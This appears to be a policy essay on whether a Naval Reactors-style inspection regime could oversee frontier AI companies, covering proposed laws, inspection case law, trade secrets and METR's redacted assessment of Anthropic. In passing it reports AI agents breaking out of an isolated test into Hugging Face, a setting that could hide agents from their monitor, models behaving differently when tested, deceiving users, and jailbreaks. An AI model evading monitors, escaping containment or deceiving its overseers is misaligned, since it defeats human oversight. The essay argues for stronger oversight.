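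Quarterly reports would match the default schedule in California's law on frontier AI, under which companies send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a dangerous training run could start and finish between two reports. Naval Reactors' field offices sent letters every two weeks, which left a much shorter gap.

Escalation is the weakest part of the design. A company's board can overrule its managers, but it has its own reasons to keep a product on schedule. Charnock and colleagues would eventually like evaluators to take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body. They doubt that this is practical while assessments are voluntary, because companies could avoid it by declining to take part. They see a similar problem with the voluntary system as a whole, because a company that invites scrutiny takes on legal and reputational risks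 that a more secretive rival avoids. Even their full recommendations would not let an evaluator stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

### Proposals to put evaluators in by law

A law could make every frontier AI company accept evaluators, but so far states have required less. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. These audits are closer to INPO's periodic visits than to a Naval Reactors field office.

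In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic already hosts evaluators, so a law would impose on its competitors a burden it has accepted voluntarily. But this also supports Amodei's case, because without a law competitors can avoid that burden.

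Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of them was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far the government would go:

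- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before it released an advanced model.
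- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to Naval Reactors, because its evaluators would work for the government and its regulator would have some power to act on what they found. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in an industry where the METR exercise at Anthropic, both OpenAI exercises and all the current arrangements happened within nine months. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The White House has preferred to let the industry police itself. In September an official told Curi that companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them.

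### The current arrangements beside a field office

The Naval Reactors staff numbers in this table are from 2003.

| | Naval Reactors field offices | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspectors | The US government | METR and Redwood | METR | Apollo Research |
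| How many | About 70 at each laboratory, 6 to 20 at each shipyard | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| For how long | Permanently | 6 days | No fixed end | 4 months |
| What they may see | Nuclear work and its records, at any hour | Data that OpenAI supplied, and staff on request | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff |
| Whom they tell | The director of Naval Reactors | OpenAI and the public, after redactions | Anthropic and the public, after redactions | OpenAI and the public, after redactions |
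| What they can stop | Any unsafe work, including a running reactor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Six evaluators are as many as Naval Reactors had in its smallest shipyard offices, although those offices could call on the engineers at headquarters. At the ratio in its laboratories, one overseer for every 40 employees, six people would be enough for a company of only 240. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and AI agents do much of the work that needs watching.

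The AI evaluators are ahead of a field office in that they publish their conclusions and can tell the public when a company has removed something important. Publicity is the main pressure METR and Apollo can apply, since they have no power to give orders.

That pressure depends on the companies continuing to let inspectors in. If METR published something Anthropic disliked, Anthropic could end the arrangement, though this would do some damage to its reputation. A shipyard cannot remove its Naval Reactors field office and keep building nuclear submarines.

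## Whether expertise and authority would carry over to commercial AI companies

Congress could make it as hard for an AI company to remove its inspectors as it is for a shipyard. But the inspectors would also have to understand the work and be able to stop it. The case for giving an AI office the expertise and authority of Naval Reactors therefore rests on four premises:

1. The government can recruit people who are able to judge frontier AI work.
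2. Those people can write requirements that separate safe work from unsafe work.
3. They can lawfully enter a private company and stop what it is doing.
4. The companies will comply even when it costs them money.

### Recruiting people who can judge the work

Pay is the obvious obstacle to recruiting AI researchers into government. The government's main pay scale stops at $197,200 a year in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven times as much, not counting salaries. A few very large awards probably raise the average, and the stock could lose value, but most researchers would still take a large pay cut to join the government. They would probably also have to sell any stock in their old employer, because federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances.

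The number of inspectors an AI office would need depends on which part of Naval Reactors it copied. In 2003 the laboratories had one overseer for every 39 employees, by NASA's count. The shipyards have roughly one for every 580 to 1,900 workers, an estimate that combines NASA's figures for the shipyard offices with the Department of Energy's 2025 workforce total. The table applies both ratios to an AI company with 5,000 employees and to five companies of that size.

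| Ratio | Inspectors for one company | Inspectors for five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories (1 to 39) | 128 | 640 |
| Shipyards (1 to 580–1,900) | 3 to 9 | 15 to 45 |

The laboratory ratio is probably the better guide. AI researchers design new things, as the laboratories do, whereas shipyard workers mostly follow instructions that headquarters has already approved. However, 128 may be too many, because the laboratory field offices also administer a government contract. Counting employees leaves out the company's AI agents. Inspectors could use their own agents, but the team that did so at OpenAI could not rule out that the model had misled them.

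The government could afford even the larger number of inspectors, 640. If Congress lifted the pay cap and each inspector earned $1 million a year, their salaries would cost $640 million a year, or about 27 per cent of Naval Reactors' latest budget request through the Department of Energy. Congress already lets the main bank regulators set their own pay scales, which is a precedent for lifting the cap.

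Finding qualified staff would be harder. Rickover hired students and trained them himself rather than compete for experienced engineers. That suits a technology where ten-year-old knowledge is still mostly useful. An AI inspector's knowledge would go out of date much faster, so the office would need a steady supply of people who had recently worked at the companies, and many of them would want to go back. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect company secrets when evaluators leave. These would also reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but they would make the job less attractive to the people the office most needs.

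Perhaps inspectors need not be as expert as the people they inspect. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* points out that governments supervise aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug safety even though the companies know more than the regulators. This argument is fair if the inspectors' job is to ask good questions and check the answers, but less convincing if they have to approve designs, as Naval Reactors does, because an official who knows less than the company has to rely on its judgement.

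The government could also rely on private auditors, who can earn private-sector salaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign auditors to those companies so that none could choose a lenient one. The proposal is partly a response to Supreme Court rulings that, it argues, have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. After that ruling, a fixed term like that of the director of Naval Reactors might protect the head of an AI office less than intended.

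Experience so far suggests that a small office could be staffed. METR needed only one capable person to find serious gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring a few dozen good inspectors therefore seems realistic, but several hundred would be very hard to find quickly.

A staff shortage would matter most if the law set the office a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a plan that would require the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate each frontier model before release, but would let the developer release the model anyway if the centre did not finish in time. Under such a rule, an office that was always behind would do little to constrain companies.

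### Writing requirements for a technology that keeps changing

Inspectors need standards to judge against. By 2003 the Program's specifications drew on 27 plant designs and more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation, and its engineers revised them periodically as they learned more. NASA also found that the specifications required different groups to do several different safety analyses, which made it more likely that one group would notice what another had missed. The physics of reactors has not changed since *Nautilus*, and an engineer can calculate whether a core will shut down with a control rod stuck outside it before anyone builds the core.

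Nobody can do a comparable calculation for an AI model. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. They judge its safety largely by giving it tasks and studying what it does. Unlike a pump, a model may also behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested.

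There is no agreed measure of failure either. If a model deceives its user in one of every 10,000 test tasks, and the tests are representative, it will deceive someone about 1,000 times a day once customers give it ten million tasks a day. Most of these deceptions might be trivial, such as a false report that it had checked a file, but one might conceal a break-in. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can set a benchmark for severe core damage because engineers broadly agree on what core damage is, whereas an AI regulator would first have to decide which deceptions to count.

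A dispute in June 2026 over Anthropic's Fable 5 model was about this kind of question. The model had safeguards against its use for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers from the company, the US and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The government then learned of what Anthropic considered a much narrower trick, and forced the company to withdraw the model.

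Anthropic replied that the trick had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It thought that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the public has not seen all the government's evidence. But neither side could point to an agreed rule on how serious a jailbreak must be before a company has to recall its model.

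Rickover did not begin with 5,400 reactor-years of experience either. He compensated with large margins and several layers of protection, and an AI office could do something similar through the safeguards it requires. For example, it could require a company to monitor every internal agent, ensure that nobody can evade the monitor by changing a single setting, and prevent agents in an isolated test from reaching outside systems. Inspectors could test all of these today. The flaw METR found at Anthropic would have violated the rule about settings, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have violated the rule about isolation.

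Several proposals take this approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. Such rules might last longer, since a company's duty to protect its secrets does not change with each new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends looking at the whole organisation, and proposes a scale of assurance levels to clarify what different audits can and cannot establish. Readers could use the scale to judge how much confidence to place in an audit, but it would not define how safe a model has to be.

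Even rules about safeguards may quickly become outdated. ARI warns that automated AI research is the ability most likely to advance too fast for any fixed schedule for reviewing standards. It wants developers to give the government confidential reports on this work every quarter and to report important changes within four business days. A Naval Reactors engineer who is unsure about a new part can usually impose a cautious temporary limit while colleagues study it. An AI office could do the same, but by the time it finished studying one system, it might need to study a different one.

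The second premise is therefore partly true. Inspectors could already use written requirements to tell a careful company from a careless one, but not to tell reliably whether a particular model was safe to release. Naval Reactors makes a comparable decision whenever it approves a core. Requirements for safeguards are also less useful after release, when customers run the model on systems the developer does not control. An AI office with Naval Reactors' technical authority would often have to rely on its own judgement, which would make its decisions harder to predict and easier to challenge in court.

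### The right to enter and inspect

The laboratories that Naval Reactors inspects belong to the government, and the private shipyards accept its staff as a condition of their work. An AI company owns or rents its offices, and the Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. Several Supreme Court cases suggest what an inspection law would have to contain.

In 1975 the owner of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, refused to let a federal workplace safety inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with him in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), but it made such warrants fairly easy to get. The agency can get one by showing a judge that it chose the business under a reasonable general plan for inspections, even if it has no evidence that the business has broken a rule.

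The court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, such as selling guns or liquor, whose owners know when they go into business that inspectors will come. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which arose from a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard, sets three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
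- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The court struck down the rule because a hotel that objected could not put its case to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. It said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and saw nothing inherently dangerous in running a hotel.

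Frontier AI would probably not qualify today, because the federal government regulates it so little. But a company whose own executives warn of catastrophe would struggle to argue that its work is as harmless as a hotel's. Being a new industry would not necessarily protect it. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation could qualify. It reasoned that such a rule would exempt new and dangerous industries, and gave nuclear power as an example.

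Congress has authorised on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production, as Charnock and colleagues note. The federal rule for nuclear plants requires owners to give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, which is close to what Amodei promised outside evaluators. A similar law for AI companies would have a good chance of surviving in court if it named the activities and records that inspectors could examine. A law that let them read anything at any time would be more doubtful, because *Burger* requires limits on inspections. If the courts insisted on warrants, the office could still get them under *Barlow's*, though a company might use the delay to hide or fix problems.

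The power to stop work also raises a First Amendment problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless. These would normally include clear standards, prompt decisions and quick access to a court. Clear standards would be the hardest to provide, for the same reasons that the second premise is doubtful.

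### How Washington withdrew two Anthropic models

The government has already stopped a release, even though it had no inspectors or dedicated law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation with frontier developers and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before it could give any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

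The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign national worldwide. Since 2009 the department had repeatedly advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power.

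Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users see a model's answers but never its weights, so treating access as a release of the technology is a stretch. The department could reply that a rival might train a copy on the model's answers to a vast number of questions. But the department's rules on releases to foreigners within the United States already exclude compiled software, which an engineer can also copy with enough effort.

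A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, before any court had settled the matter. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the company would begin restoring access the next day. In July a Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

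The episode is strong evidence that the government can stop a company quickly even when its legal authority is doubtful. But the order was a poor substitute for one from a Naval Reactors field office. A field office representative can identify the fault, so the site's managers know what they have to explain to the director. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. An export order also does little to stop American employees from training a dangerous model or using it inside the company.

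On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of openly as it had planned. The administration approved an open release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that officials could secretly favour a political party or a competitor when deciding who gets early access.

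The administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" in August but did not publish it. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, noted in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Naval Reactors also keeps most of its technical requirements secret, but anyone can read the statutes that define who makes its decisions and what they may decide. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would make the third premise much more secure.

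### Compliance when safety costs money

Anthropic and OpenAI both obeyed in June, although Anthropic thought its order was a mistake. This is encouraging for the fourth premise, but the demands were public, and anyone could have checked whether Fable 5 was still available. It is much harder to check whether a researcher has told the inspectors about a worrying result in the middle of a training run.

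If inspectors wanted two more months of tests on a model expected to earn $500 million a month, the AI company would have to put off $1 billion in revenue and might permanently lose customers who moved to a rival in the meantime. If the Bettis laboratory needed two more months to test a valve seal, the government would pay for the work and the operating company would still receive its fixed fee. No rival could sell the Navy a different reactor in the meantime. A manager at the AI company therefore has a much stronger reason than one at Bettis to keep quiet about a result that might prompt more tests.

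AI companies differ from the Program's contractors only in degree, because some of those contractors also answer to shareholders and have fixed-price contracts. But the Navy is the only customer for their reactor parts and ships, so they cannot avoid its requirements by selling to someone else. An AI company can sell to the public, and its investors expect it to. A few safety-minded executives may accept delays anyway, but this would be harder if their competitors did not.

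### Ways to change the incentives

The easiest remedy to introduce would be for government agencies to refuse to buy models from any company that did not admit inspectors. This would probably influence companies that want defence work, but the government is only one customer among many. Anthropic has been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, after a dispute over contract terms, and has kept selling to others. The Navy's power as a customer comes from buying everything, and no plausible amount of government spending on AI would reproduce that.

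Licensing would be stronger than oversight through government contracts, because a company could not escape inspection by giving up its contracts. GovAI proposes that Congress ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Belfield suggests enforcing this by allowing only companies that comply to accumulate the large numbers of advanced chips that frontier training needs. The chips are easier to control than software because few companies make them.

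A computing threshold would at least be easy to measure. According to Belfield, 10^26 operations had become a standard by 2024 for deciding which training runs deserve extra scrutiny. But computing is only a proxy for danger, and a better training method could produce a dangerous model with less of it. The government might also hesitate to withdraw a licence from a company that much of the economy depended on, just as the Navy could not do without Electric Boat. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a delay to one training run, would be easier to use and therefore more believable.

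A licence alone does not remove competitive pressure, because a company that cuts corners without being caught still gets ahead. A shared limit on pace could help. If every company had to wait the same two months before release, each would earn revenue later, but none would lose customers to a rival that had skipped the tests. Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one would work similarly.

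Each company would still gain by secretly breaking the limit, so inspectors would have to check compliance. Charnock and colleagues list this as a possible future job for embedded evaluators. It may suit them better than judging whether a model is safe, because they could check dates and computing records against a written rule. But an American limit would not bind Chinese developers, and if those developers were catching up, the companies would have a good argument for relaxing it.

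Public ownership would come closest to the naval arrangement. The government could own the computers and the models and pay a company a fixed fee to do the research, as it does at Bettis and Knolls. The company would then have no product of its own to rush to market. Belfield describes a version in which the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with private companies, and argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies.

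Public ownership would be very expensive. Belfield expected the largest training runs possible by 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, while Naval Reactors' latest budget request to Congress was $2.39 billion. The government would also have to buy out existing AI companies or compete with them, whereas Rickover's contractors had no established business in naval reactors to give up. Public ownership also wouldn't remove every reason to hurry. The Soviet government owned its submarine yards and still rushed its early ships to sea to catch up with the Americans. A public AI project with a foreign rival could face the same pressure, and the officials responsible for its safety would work for the government that wanted it finished.

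## Whether secrecy would carry over to commercial AI companies

If the government owned the leading AI models, it would also own the secrets behind them, as it does with naval reactors. The Bettis laboratory cannot withhold a core design from headquarters as confidential, because the government owns the design. An AI company owns its training methods and, unless a law or contract requires otherwise, can keep them from its overseers as well as its rivals.

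### State secrets and trade secrets

The government classifies most state secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. They must also expect its release to damage national security. A training method that a company developed with its own money normally fails the first condition, however dangerous it may be.

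The Pentagon could classify a model it paid a company to build, and federal testers could classify their own results from testing a commercial model. An AI office might therefore write classified inspection reports about unclassified research.

Information can be Restricted Data, the category that covers reactor cores, regardless of who owns it. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to win a temporary court order barring a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the author had worked from unclassified sources. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the act could constitutionally cover a private citizen's own work.

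Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would raise the same constitutional doubt. It would also come late, because thousands of private researchers in several countries already know how to train frontier models. When Congress created the category in 1946, by contrast, nearly everyone who knew much about reactors had worked for a government.

A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner need not show that releasing it would harm anyone else. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of the law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. But a company may keep a method secret purely to stay ahead of its competitors and, unless a disclosure law applies, may also withhold an embarrassing test result.

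### How the law protects trade secrets given to the government

Congress can give a regulator the power to demand trade secrets, but under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals one without legal authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. Congress could still require an AI office to publish some of what it learns, because the act allows disclosures that are authorized by law.

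In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered how far Congress can go in letting an agency disclose and use a company's trade secrets. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data, which it said had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. The agency could publish some of these data and use them to assess competitors' products. The court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for them if it discloses them.

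Whether the government had to pay depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so the government might owe compensation for data submitted in those years. After 1978 the law stated how the agency would use and publish the data, and Monsanto applied to sell its pesticides anyway.

An AI law could therefore require a lot of disclosure if it set out the terms in advance. The pesticide law is a useful model because it treated safety data differently from manufacturing methods, which the agency generally could not publish. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. It distinguished the earlier pesticide case by observing that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides;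 they are a healthy snack". A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a dangerous pesticide or an ordinary product.

Trade secrets also make it harder to copy one of Naval Reactors' best habits, sharing information among its sites. Bettis sends copies of its proposals to Knolls, and sites learn from each other's incident reports. Suppose government inspectors at one AI company found that changing a single setting could hide an agent from its monitor, as METR found at Anthropic. They could tell a rival company to check for the same weakness. But if the rival asked how the first company had fixed it, the inspectors might have to refuse, because the answer could reveal how that company's monitoring worked.

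Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Safety information may therefore not reach the people who need it unless Congress authorises the inspectors to pass on what they find.

### The case for confidential inspectors

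Some information about frontier models should stay secret no matter who owns it. If a company published a model's weights so that outsiders could test them, it could never take them back. Attackers could use published details of an unrepaired security hole, or of how a model had helped someone design a pathogen. Inspectors can examine all of this in private and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It hopes that its arrangement with evaluators, which gives them deep access, will bring their understanding of its systems closer to its own.

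According to Charnock and colleagues, working on site also allows tighter physical security than remote access, but makes evaluators more likely to come across secrets by accident. The suggested precautions, which include supervising the evaluators and limiting what they can take away, would help prevent theft. However, a company that watches which files its inspectors open will also learn what they suspect.

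### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of confidential inspection. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models help build their successors, a company may produce new models faster than outsiders can examine them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

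Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's own scores for them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup had been 1.3 times or 3 times. Its staff did not all agree. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

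Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the confidential details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them for similar reasons.

Readers could still check part of the reasoning. METR published its analysis of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers could see that the index alone was compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the pace.

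The inside data clearly helped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

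METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. This is a serious loss, because whether the acceleration will continue matters more than whether the present figure is 1.4 or 1.9. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

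However, METR found and published information that outsiders could not have discovered. Brinsa recounts that in the public version of an August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. METR read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

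The public statement left out a doubt that readers would have wanted to know, though it was not strictly false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

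Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since evidence about what had sped up its research could help competitors do the same and leave everyone less time for safety work. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. The terms were still better than those of an earlier agreement, under which Anthropic could veto an entire review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report under that earlier agreement, though Anthropic made no redactions to it.

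In September, Cotra, who works for METR, argued that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether they are competent or whether they are too friendly to the company. Cotra thought that a careful reader of the report on the Hugging Face incident could interpret it about as well as its authors could. Readers of the November assessment cannot do this, so someone who suspects that METR was too kind to Anthropic, or too alarmed, cannot settle the question.

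### Who watches a secret overseer

A government office with a legal right to see the evidence would not have to accept a company's redactions. But the public would then have to trust the office, as it now has to trust METR. The office would also answer to politicians who have their own dealings with the companies.

The nearest thing to such an office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department body that tests AI models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

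In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two unnamed former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

The centre was already weak. In April its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has had only an acting director since, and it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Naval Reactors spends about seven times that $10 million on the salaries and running costs of its Department of Energy staff.

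There is a reasonable case for moving the centre closer to the White House, which could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information of coordination problems, and a small unit inside a large department may struggle to get other agencies to act. Rickover also benefited from powerful friends.

The law lets the director of Naval Reactors take safety concerns straight to the secretary of energy or the secretary of the navy, so direct access to senior politicians is not a problem in itself. But through an informal reporting line, politicians could also give instructions without leaving a record that Congress could later examine.

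The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why this could matter. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems.

Courts have reached different conclusions about two designations, each made under a different law. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to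 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the majority of the appeals court agreed. The concern is real, because a commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that its maker will not change how it behaves. It is also reasonable to want elected officials, rather than a company, to decide which lawful uses the military makes of its tools. But the argument about influence would apply to almost any AI supplier that keeps control of its models, including those that have had no dispute with the Pentagon.

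Anthropic could at least fight the designations in court and explain its objections to the public. A company would find it harder to resist pressure based on secret inspections. The inspectors would know about every failed test and unfinished repair, and officials in a contract dispute might want to use that knowledge. There is no evidence that this happened to Anthropic. But companies that feared such pressure would be less candid with inspectors, and an overseer depends on candour more than anything else. Congress could reduce the danger by forbidding officials to use inspection findings in decisions about government contracts.

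### Four remedies compared

The main alternatives are an inspector general, a fixed term for the director, outside readers who work for Congress, and public reports that mark what has been left out.

Review by congressional staff with security clearances has the best precedent. In 1991, GAO read Naval Reactors' classified files and found no pattern of officials using secrecy to hide problems. Reviewers of an AI office would need clearances to see its state secrets, and they would have to follow strict confidentiality rules to protect the companies' trade secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full assessment and to subpoena Anthropic for it if necessary.

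Companies would have some reason to object to showing Congress their files, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A company could not sue a member who read out one of its trade secrets. Congress tends to look only when something has caught its attention. A small permanent team with AI expertise would be more useful than an occasional subpoena, because it could compare one year's files with the next.

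**An inspector general** would be better at catching favouritism or leaks. Inspectors general work inside government departments, have wide access to records and report to both Congress and the department's head. The Commerce Department already has one. Inspectors general mostly examine whether officials have followed the rules, so they might notice that an office had been lenient with a political ally's company but miss that the office had misread a training run.

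A president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued.

A fixed term would make it harder to dismiss a director for an unwelcome finding. The centre's rapid changes of leadership suggest that it needs this protection, but after *Slaughter* the courts might not enforce it. A fixed term would also protect a poor director and would not reveal mistakes, so it makes sense only alongside some outside check.

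**Redacted public reports** are the only remedy here that ordinary readers can use themselves. They should say where material is missing and whether it affects the conclusions, as METR's do and as Charnock and colleagues recommend. Congress could also let a neutral reviewer settle disputes over redactions, so that neither the company nor the office could hide an unwelcome finding.

Redactions could have expiry dates. The government generally declassifies historical records automatically after at most 25 years, but a wait that long would be useless for AI. A training method may lose most of its commercial value within a year or two, so a company would have little reason to object to releasing the evidence about it then. Model weights and instructions for making pathogens would have to stay secret for longer.

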